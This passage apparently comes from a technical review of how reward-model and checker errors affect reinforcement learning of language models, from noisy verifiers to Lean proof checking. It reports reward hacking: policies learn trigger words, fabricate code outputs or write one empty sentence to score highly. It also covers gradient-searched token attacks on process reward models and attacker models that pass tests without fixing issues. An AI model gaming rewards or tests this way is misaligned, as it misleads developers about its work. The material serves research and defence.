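where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign of this expression. While J is positive, the share of bad outputs keeps falling, and a smaller J mainly makes it fall more slowly. By their estimate, training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

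They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems with no KL penalty. A program ran each solution against tests and flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 13 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
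| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, with the runs' accuracies still far apart, so we don't know whether the stronger prediction holds that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the accuracy of the clean run.

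The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Under the formula, the difference comes from how much the rewards vary. When a model solves a problem only 13 percent of the time, accepting most of its many wrong answers makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting most of its few right ones. After dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is 0.68 with the false positives and 1.56 with the false negatives. The formula predicts the reverse late in training, when most outputs are good.

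Random errors can worsen the final policy as well as slow learning. The model of Rad and colleagues predicts this when training uses a KL penalty, because the penalty balances a weaker reward signal sooner. Language models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

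A reward model can also have a positive J on average but a negative J on some prompts. The leading model on RM-Bench in 2024 usually ranked elaborate wrong answers above concise right ones. Such a model can have a negative J, and push the policy the wrong way, on prompts where the policy produces only those two kinds of answer.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly by training two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could build errors into the checker and still measure true accuracy. Before training, the models answered 21 and 16 percent of problems correctly. The table gives their accuracy afterward.

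| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
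| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Of these, a checker that accepts nearly right answers is the most similar to a reward model that misses small but decisive edits. Both models improved at first, but within about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all samples for a problem then received the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero. The policy had learned to produce near misses, which earned the same reward as correct answers.

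The two trigger words had different effects because different behavior tended to accompany them. The models learned to open with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic much as before, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. With "python", the models tended to write code and then make up its result, and training reinforced all of this behavior. This checker never rejected a right answer, so J could never fall below zero. The rule that training won't collapse if J is nonnegative therefore fails when errors depend on the content of the output.

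Egashira and colleagues measure the habit that comes with a trigger by the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would receive from a perfect checker. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Two of these had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14). The first appeared in 12.8 percent of outputs before training, and final accuracy was 2 percent. The second appeared in 5.9 percent of outputs before training, and final accuracy was 89 percent because the model stopped using the phrase before the checker's error could reinforce it. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at the start.

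Another experiment shows that the initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. The team took the checker that accepts nearly right answers and halved its range of accepted errors, so that it accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, probably because the reward pushed the model consistently in that direction.

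False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

Using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make most plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

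These experiments use an easy task and errors that the researchers designed. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern with checkers whose errors nobody planted. Errors that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while other errors mostly delay learning or gradually reduce accuracy. However, of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

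### Process reward models under increasing pressure

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole solution, which should make a single false step easier to catch. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this with two families of open models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, so the team used its score at the last step. A Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score at any step.

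They first edited math problems or their solutions, without any optimization. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Edit | Skywork, 7B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Remove the problem | −0.20 | −0.07 |

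Edits that preserved the reasoning hardly changed the scores, so neither model was over-sensitive to wording. The models reacted much less consistently to edits that should have lowered the score. Some weak reactions may be justified, since a false assumption does little damage to a solution if no later step uses it. The study also pairs solutions with unrelated problems, but its results for this edit conflict. The discussion describes a large typical drop for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, while the summary statistics give average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

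Next, Tiwari and colleagues used the models' gradients to search for token sequences that raise the score of a flawed solution. They optimized each sequence on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school math competition, then added it to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME. A sequence of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on the 2025 solutions from 0.31 to 0.92 without correcting any of their errors.

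The larger models resisted this attack to some extent. At best, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score from 0.32 to 0.39, and adding 100 tokens lowered the Qwen model's average from 0.29 to 0.25. Size may not fully explain the Qwen result, because that model's lowest step score is used as the overall score, so an addition that scores well cannot make up for one bad step. The samples are also small.

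Finally, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With the Qwen model, on which the gradient search had failed completely, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a reward model that checks for the first error has nothing to penalize.

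To see what the trained policy had learned from the Skywork model, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the rephrased versions. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent, which the team attributes to style. The other 57 percent didn't depend on the exact wording, but it doesn't represent better mathematics, since accuracy was still near zero.

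In the first test, rephrasing changed scores by only 0.02 on average. The comparison isn't exact, because that test used the larger Skywork model and this one used the smaller. Still, the difference suggests that a reward model can appear insensitive to style until a policy starts searching for styles that score highly.

The choice of problems made exploitation especially likely because the policy could solve almost none of them. Nearly everything the reward model scored highly was therefore wrong, as in the calculation that opened this section. A policy that often solved the problems would have had more correct solutions to learn from.

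### Reward errors that do no harm

Not every scoring error affects the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case they consider, where outputs share no features, training pushes the score that determines an output's probability at a rate equal to

(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

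Training lowers the probability of an output whose reward is below average, so scoring a bad output −0.5 instead of −1 usually makes little difference. An error on a very improbable output is also harmless at first because training barely changes that output's probability. But the guarantee Shang and colleagues prove for such errors weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it offers little protection in a long run.

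Some reward errors even help, because accurate rewards can stall learning. Suppose a correct output has probability 1 percent and true quality 1, a near miss has probability 50 percent and true quality 0.8, and everything else has true quality −1. With accurate rewards, the average reward is −0.08. The push on each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the near miss and 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011 for the correct output. Training therefore favors the near miss, even though its reward is lower. Once the near miss dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, both pushes are small, and learning stalls.

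If the reward model wrongly gives the near miss −1, the average is −0.98. Training then lowers the near miss's probability and raises the correct output's from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that learning can take arbitrarily longer with accurate rewards than with this mistaken one, if the correct output is rare enough at the start.

The conclusion may be weaker for real near-miss pairs, because a correct program and its faulty version share almost every token, and making one more probable tends to make the other more probable too. Shang and colleagues find that a mediocre output need not block progress if it resembles the best one in this way. Scoring near misses harshly is therefore most useful when the policy's common mistake follows a different approach from the correct solution.

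The analysis also bears on partial credit. The team trained a small Qwen model on prompts with two requirements and compared giving half credit for each with giving credit only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier, a policy trained with half credit could end up meeting only that one, while all-or-nothing credit could teach it to meet both. In other cases, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing credit failed, presumably because some policies need to be rewarded for a first step.

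These results make reward models harder to evaluate, because two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes that differ greatly in importance. Shang and colleagues therefore devised a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse output still scores below the policy's average. They used 13 reward models to train each of four policies. The new measure usually predicted the resulting improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

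### Training reward models on their own mistakes

One defense is to find a reward model's errors before the policy does and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to attack the reward model. The attacker earns a high reward for outputs that this reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. The developers then add about 1,000 of these outputs to the preference data as rejected answers, each paired with an ordinary answer as the preferred one, and retrain the reward model. They do this twice.

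The attacks worked on models with up to 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the attacker's output was worse than an ordinary answer in 79 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the target. The outputs were often obviously bad. Some just repeated the prompt, and others had nonsense in the middle.

After this training, policies could improve for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is stability. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

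Adv-RM is less suited to finding near misses. It finds an error only if the two reward models disagree, and both may fail to penalize the `- 1` that makes the price loop stop early. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors that all the models share. They also found that disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attacker's outputs, but only −0.05 among ordinary samples, where most near misses would be.

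*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. It starts with a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each token, it considers the most probable continuations and favors one that the reward model scores low. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. Similarly, a policy trained on reversed preferences yields bad answers with undeservedly high scores. REFORM runs this search on the 5 percent of training pairs that it treats as most influential, then adds the failures it finds to the training data with corrected labels.

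Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about harmful and harmless answers. They made answers wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful words, or put them in capitals. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's, although the retrained model did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so drops of that size could be due to chance.

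REFORM relies on the starting policy to guarantee that an answer is good or bad. This assumption is plausible for harmlessness, because a policy trained to be harmless seldom writes something harmful by changing one word. But a policy trained to write correct programs still writes some incorrect ones, so REFORM might label a program with an off-by-one error as a good answer that deserves a higher score. Running each program before labeling it would solve this problem.

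The published experiments described here did not test either method on small decisive edits. Evidence for defenses of this kind is generally limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### A sharp rise in reward as a warning sign

Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF, a proposed variant of RLHF, tries to detect exploitation during training without finding the reward model's errors in advance. It compares the reward of the policy's greedy output, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, with the reward of a randomly sampled output. If the greedy output scores much higher, the method treats this as a sign that the policy has found a narrow peak in the reward, and the method then limits further movement toward that peak.

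The idea makes sense if true quality changes gradually, because a sudden local rise in reward is then more likely to be a scoring error than a real improvement. It makes much less sense if one token decides whether a program works. Suppose a policy writes the correct price loop 60 percent of the time and the faulty one 40 percent of the time, and an exact checker scores them 1 and 0. The greedy output is correct and scores 1, while samples average 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. Now suppose a reward model gives 1 to outputs with a meaningless phrase and 0 to the rest, and that the greedy output and 60 percent of samples contain the phrase. The gap is again 0.4. The method would hold back learning equally in both cases, although the first policy is learning what it should.

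If the policy writes the correct loop only 40 percent of the time, the greedy output is the faulty loop, and the method does not intervene. It mistakenly starts to hold learning back just after the correct loop becomes more probable than the faulty one, and the gap closes only as the faulty loop disappears.

The method can also miss real exploitation. A checker that accepts every nearly right answer rewards a broad range of outputs, so there may be no narrow peak to detect. Tiwari and colleagues found that the region of high reward around their optimized 100-token sequences for the smaller Skywork model was about twice as large as the region around random ones (1.49 against 0.69 on their measure). This is only indirect evidence, because they varied the input tokens, not the policy's parameters. The method also misses exploitation once a policy always writes the same empty sentence, as it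 did with the Qwen reward model, because its greedy output and its random samples are then identical and the gap is zero.

A large gap is therefore a better reason to inspect the outputs than to penalize them. Running the price program once on a short list of prices would show whether the rise in reward reflected a real improvement.

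## Code tests and proof checkers as the source of reward

Running a program can show that even a small edit broke it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train models. A test suite, an answer key or a proof checker gives each output a reward, usually 1 or 0, and an algorithm such as GRPO trains the policy on these rewards. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and attribute the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, which combined it with GRPO.

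A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones, and a proof checker examines each inference, so two outputs that differ by one character can receive opposite verdicts. Near misses are harder for a learned reward model to judge because their text is so close to that of a correct output.

### A near-miss program and a near-miss proof

This version of the price program stops one item early:

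```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

| Test input | Expected | Without `- 1` | With `- 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 5, 9]` | 17 | 17 | 8 (fails) |
| `[4]` | 4 | 4 | 0 (fails) |
| `[]` | 0 | 0 | 0 (passes) |
| `[6, 0]` | 6 | 6 | 6 (passes) |

If the reward requires passing all four tests, the correct program gets 1 and the faulty one gets 0. Renaming `s`, a neutral edit, leaves the reward unchanged. But a suite with only the last two tests would also give the faulty program 1.

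Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every inference. Here is the proof that x³ < x when 0 < x < 1:

```
theorem cube_lt (x : ℝ) (h0 : 0 < x) (h1 : x < 1) : x^3 < x := by
  have a : x^2 < x := by nlinarith [mul_pos h0 (sub_pos.mpr h1)]
  have b : x^3 < x^2 := by nlinarith [mul_pos (pow_pos h0 2) (sub_pos.mpr h1)]
  exact lt_trans b a
```

The first line states the theorem for a real number x, with two named assumptions. Steps `a` and `b` are the two inequalities. `nlinarith` is a routine that searches for a proof of an inequality, here using the facts in brackets. The last line chains the two steps.

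Suppose step `b` reads `x^3 > x^2` instead. The step is false, so `nlinarith` finds no proof and Lean reports an error on that line. The last line would fail too, because the reversed inequality doesn't chain with `a`. Lean therefore rejects the proof even though its conclusion is true.

Lean can also reject a harmless edit. Weakening step `b` to `x^3 ≤ x^2` leaves the argument valid in ordinary mathematics, but the Lean proof fails because `lt_trans` accepts only strict inequalities. Replacing `lt_trans` with `lt_of_le_of_lt` fixes it.

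### When nearly every reward is zero

On a hard task, almost every output fails an exact check. If a policy succeeds with probability p and GRPO samples n outputs, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ.

Only these mixed groups provide a gradient, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. The table shows the chances for groups of 16.

| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Mixed |
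|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the policy writes about 1,000 outputs for every group that teaches it anything.

Larger groups would contain a success more often, but a low success rate also slows learning in a way that extra samples can't fix. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the average squared difference between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.001 when p is 0.1 percent.

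Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Lowering the variance by a factor of 250, as in this example, multiplies that minimum time by about 6.3. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small near the starting policy, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients, which is equivalent to having unlimited samples.

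An accurate reward model can still give rewards that vary too little for a policy to learn quickly. A model that gives every correct program 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.50 ranks every correct program above every incorrect one, but its rewards barely vary. Rescaling the rewards would solve the problem here, but not when the model's rewards differ only on outputs that the policy almost never writes. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve a policy than an almost completely inaccurate one.

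Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same test suite can be nearly useless for training a weak model but informative for a stronger one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward with higher variance sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did. This is the main argument for giving partial credit for incomplete work.

### Partial credit, easier tasks and lemmas

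In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a C++ program that cleans up phone numbers. Twelve checks cover requirements such as removing punctuation and rejecting invalid area codes. A program gains 1/12 for each check it passes and loses 1/12 for each it fails, so passing all twelve earns a reward of 1 and passing ten earns 2/3. Two programs that each fail some checks can therefore receive different rewards, and GRPO can use that difference to train the model.

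However, the number of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. On the ten inputs used earlier to test `largest`, a program that always returns the first number passes five tests. The version with `>` reversed to `<` passes only two, although changing one token would repair it. If a group contained only these two programs, training would favor the first, even though it never compares the numbers.

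A developer can limit the damage by making partial credit smaller than the reward for success. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.0 points for a correct repair, while all its other rewards together can vary by at most 2.6, so every correct repair scores above every incorrect one. This doesn't help when a group contains no correct repair, as is the case for most groups on hard tasks, because partial credit then decides the whole update.

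A curriculum instead chooses tasks that the policy can sometimes solve. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues kept a task only if the model solved it on the first attempt in one, two or three of four trials. A task with a 50 percent success rate passes this filter 87.5 percent of the time, and one with a 0.1 percent success rate passes only 0.4 percent of the time. The filter may therefore exclude the tasks that would help most with a new ability until the policy improves and the developers repeat the selection.

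The resulting model solved 45.2 percent of 26 C++ tasks on the first attempt, compared with 1.9 percent for the original model. Not all of the gain can be attributed to the curriculum, because the model had also gone through earlier training, its prompts contained more information, and six of the test tasks appeared in its training data.

For proofs, intermediate lemmas can serve the same purpose as separate tests. Suppose a proof needs three independent steps and the policy has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. It completes the proof 0.1 percent of the time, and only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts provide a gradient. If each step is a separate lemma with its own reward, 81.5 percent of groups provide one for any given lemma. But a policy that chooses its own lemmas could collect rewards for true statements that don't help, such as x² ≥ 0. Developers can avoid this by choosing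 the lemmas in advance and having Lean confirm that the theorem follows from them.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Gupta and Joshi's survey collects several audits of test suites, but some of its figures need correction or context from the original papers. For example, the survey reports that the tests for the MBPP Python problems accept 15.30 percent of programs that stricter tests reject. This figure comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which sampled 16 programs per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.30 percent failed the added ones.

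Failing an added test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of these tests are faulty or use inputs that the problem rules out. Zhang therefore audited 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during later training despite failing the added tests. About 48 percent were wrong (uncertainty range 36 to 61 percent). The survey's comment that only about half of such programs are wrong refers to this second sample.

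To measure how the weak tests affected training, Zhang also trained the same model on 250 problems with GRPO, using the original tests as the reward in some runs and the added tests in others. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

Before training, the model was already writing the wrong programs that the weak tests accepted, and their share of rewarded outputs stayed flat during training. The policy apparently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests, unlike the policies that learned to trigger a checker's errors. Weak tests could still misdirect training, because in about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program had failed the added tests, so the whole positive advantage went to suspect programs. The runs lasted only 400 steps and used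 small models.

The survey also reports that a language model got a wrong patch past the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The model had been instructed to pass the tests without solving the issue. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) has since lowered the figure to 22.4 percent, or 11 of 49 tasks. The first version counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the model's passing patches were essentially the official fix.

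A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8 percent of the same tasks, so the success rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One attacker's patch applied a fix only to the exact file names in the test. However, Rajan counts any patch that behaves differently from the official fix, and some of these may be valid alternatives. When only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted, the rates are 8.2 percent for the original attacker and 21.8 percent for the stronger one.

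Better tests are hard to write automatically. The survey repeats the first version's claim that a repair procedure fixed 9 of 11 tasks, but that claim relied partly on a language model's assessment of the new tests. When Rajan ran the new tests, no version of the procedure had repaired more than two of eight tasks. In the main run, the official fix failed 61.9 percent of the new tests that gave a clear result.

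Test suites have also passed wrong patches in real training data, not just in attacks. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data used to fine-tune a coding agent. Language models reviewed the patches that behaved differently from the official fix on a case the issue describes, and classified 6.9 percent of the 873 as wrong. One patch loaded 400 components instead of 589.

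Some defects become apparent only during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks. Some tasks revealed the answer through the project's version history, and others had no problem statement.

### Larger edits and imagined bugs

Tests check only the final program, so a one-line repair and a complete rewrite earn the same reward if both pass. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models to repair programs with a single faulty line, rewarding only passed tests. As the smallest model's pass rate leveled off, its average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The share of 200 correct programs that it left unchanged also fell, from 30.8 to 20.5 percent.

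PreciseCoder adds a reward for localized edits. For each fault, the method starts from a known correct repair, replaces the part that fixes this fault with the model's own edit, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has repaired the fault. Recall is the share of faults repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repairs needed. Their harmonic mean, F₁, enters the reward:

reward = 2/3 × (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F₁.

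Suppose a model fixes the one faulty line in a program but edits four lines in total. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 1, so F₁ is 0.4 and the reward is 0.8. Changing only the faulty line would earn 1. In practice, Zhan and colleagues normalize the two parts separately within each group before combining them.

The table shows results on new problems. The last two columns come from 1,512 correct programs that the models had instructions to fix.

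| Model and training | Tests passed | Precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
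| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Test-only rewards do not always teach larger edits. On these new problems, the 4-billion-parameter model edited slightly fewer lines after test-only training than before it. For both this model and the larger one, though, a smaller share of the edited lines was necessary after training. Both models also changed more of the programs that were already correct but broke fewer of them, so many of the extra edits must have left the programs correct.

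A small edit isn't necessarily a good one, although penalizing edit size is simpler. Zhan and colleagues found that making smaller edits had a correlation of only 0.13 with passing the tests, while F₁ had a correlation of more than 0.62. A 9-billion-parameter model passed 59.3 percent of the problems when trained with a size penalty, 62.5 percent with PreciseCoder, and 63.9 percent with tests alone.

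*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a reward for staying close to the original code by a reward for code that builds and passes tests. This halved the edits of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model passed more tests when editing other models' code. PreciseCoder distinguishes necessary lines from unnecessary ones more directly, but it needs a correct repair for every training problem.

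### Rewarding tests that catch close variants

A coding agent often writes its own tests, and if it misunderstands the problem, the tests can contain the same mistake. Software engineers use mutation testing to measure how much a test detects. They make small changes to a program and count how many of the changed versions the test rejects.

Mohsin and colleagues turn this count into a reward. For each issue, the policy writes a patch and a test. A program then makes variants of the patch, for example by shifting a boundary or reversing a condition, and keeps only those that fail the benchmark's own tests. This step removes the neutral edits that those tests can detect. The policy earns credit for the share of variants that its test rejects, with a bonus for rejecting them all. It loses 0.5 points if its test accepts a wrong patch and 0.25 if it rejects a right one.

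The method also measures how much each assertion (an individual check in a test) contributes. For example, one variant of `largest` reverses `>`, another returns the last number, and a third starts `best` at 0 instead of the first number. The assertion that `[3, 9, 5]` gives 9 catches the first two. The assertion that `[-2, -7]` gives −2 catches all three. Each variant is worth one point, split equally among the assertions that catch it. The first assertion gets 1 point and the second gets 2, so an assertion gains most by catching a variant that the others miss.

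The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 230 SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. In the table, test precision is the share of correct patches among those that pass the model's tests.

| Reward | Issues fixed on first attempt | Test precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus rejecting wrong variants | 40.7% | 38.4% |
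| Plus credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding correct patches alone hardly improved the tests. Rewarding the rejection of close variants improved them substantially, and the model also fixed more issues.

Unlike the work on reward models, this study includes a trial on categories of error left out of training. The model's tests rejected 91 percent of variants made with kinds of edit used in training, 84 percent of those made with other kinds, and 74 percent of mistakes that other models had made naturally. Training on artificial near misses therefore carries over to other errors, with some loss.

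### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's kernel checks that a proof is valid for the formal statement, which may not be the statement its author intended. If the theorem about x³ used ℕ instead of ℝ, it would be vacuously true, because no natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1. A one-line proof would then earn full reward without showing anything about cubes.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of Lean problems for such defects. They reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi repeats these totals correctly. The totals are not error rates, because the audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five collections, one statement can produce several findings, and most findings are only warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. About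 half of the proven defects are unsound axioms in a single collection.

Many defects in formal statements come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Others are small errors in the statement itself. A formal version of one problem posed by Paul Erdős required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. In another case, an AI system called Aristotle solved an Erdős problem by finding a trivial proof of a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended.

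In training, a theorem statement that is too weak lets a model earn reward without solving the intended problem, while a false one gives every attempt zero reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the original statements. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

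### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check reliably by reading, and a single false step could invalidate the argument.

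The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled it without errors and several independently written checkers had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker verified the entire proof in 28 minutes.

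The case shows that exact checking can work for an enormous proof, where a wrong symbol anywhere might matter. It included no comparison with a model that lacked access to the checker, so it isn't a controlled experiment on learning from feedback.

People still had to check the statement. The proof uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already examined carefully. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly this statement.

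The release also includes its own statements for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is 0. Replacing `<` with `≤` there would make either statement false, so no proof of it could pass.

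## Humor and poetry, where no exact checker exists

No program can check whether a headline is funny the way a test suite can check whether code adds up prices correctly, so reward models for humor and poetry have to learn from people's ratings. When they pick the better of two texts, their accuracy is often not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. There are at least three possible reasons. A small edit may change the quality sharply without the reward model detecting it. People may disagree about which text is better. The reward model may also lack context that people used, such as the cartoon above a caption.

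### Three reasons for the same low accuracy

Suppose a test takes two texts that differ by a single word and compares a reward model's choice between them with the choice of one randomly selected person.

For headline pairs like Santa and police, suppose 95 percent of people prefer the same version in each pair. A reward model that barely responds to single-word changes might rank that version higher in 61 percent of pairs. It would then match a given person's choice about 60 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.05).

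Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer "summer's day" to "autumn's day" in a poem. A reward model that always picks the more popular version matches a reader's choice 60 percent of the time, and no model could do better.

The captions "I said a light lunch" and "I said a late lunch" show the effect of missing context. Under a cartoon of a man eating a lamp, 95 percent of people prefer "light", but under one of vampires in a restaurant at midnight, 95 percent prefer "late". If the lamp cartoon comes up 61 percent of the time, a reward model that reads only the captions does best by always choosing "light", and it too matches a person's choice about 60 percent of the time.

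| Difficulty | People who see everything | People who see only what the model sees | Best possible accuracy without more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp quality | 95% agree | 95% agree | 95% |
| Disagreement | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% |
| Missing context | 95% agree, but on a word that depends on the cartoon | Their choice can't depend on the cartoon | 60% |

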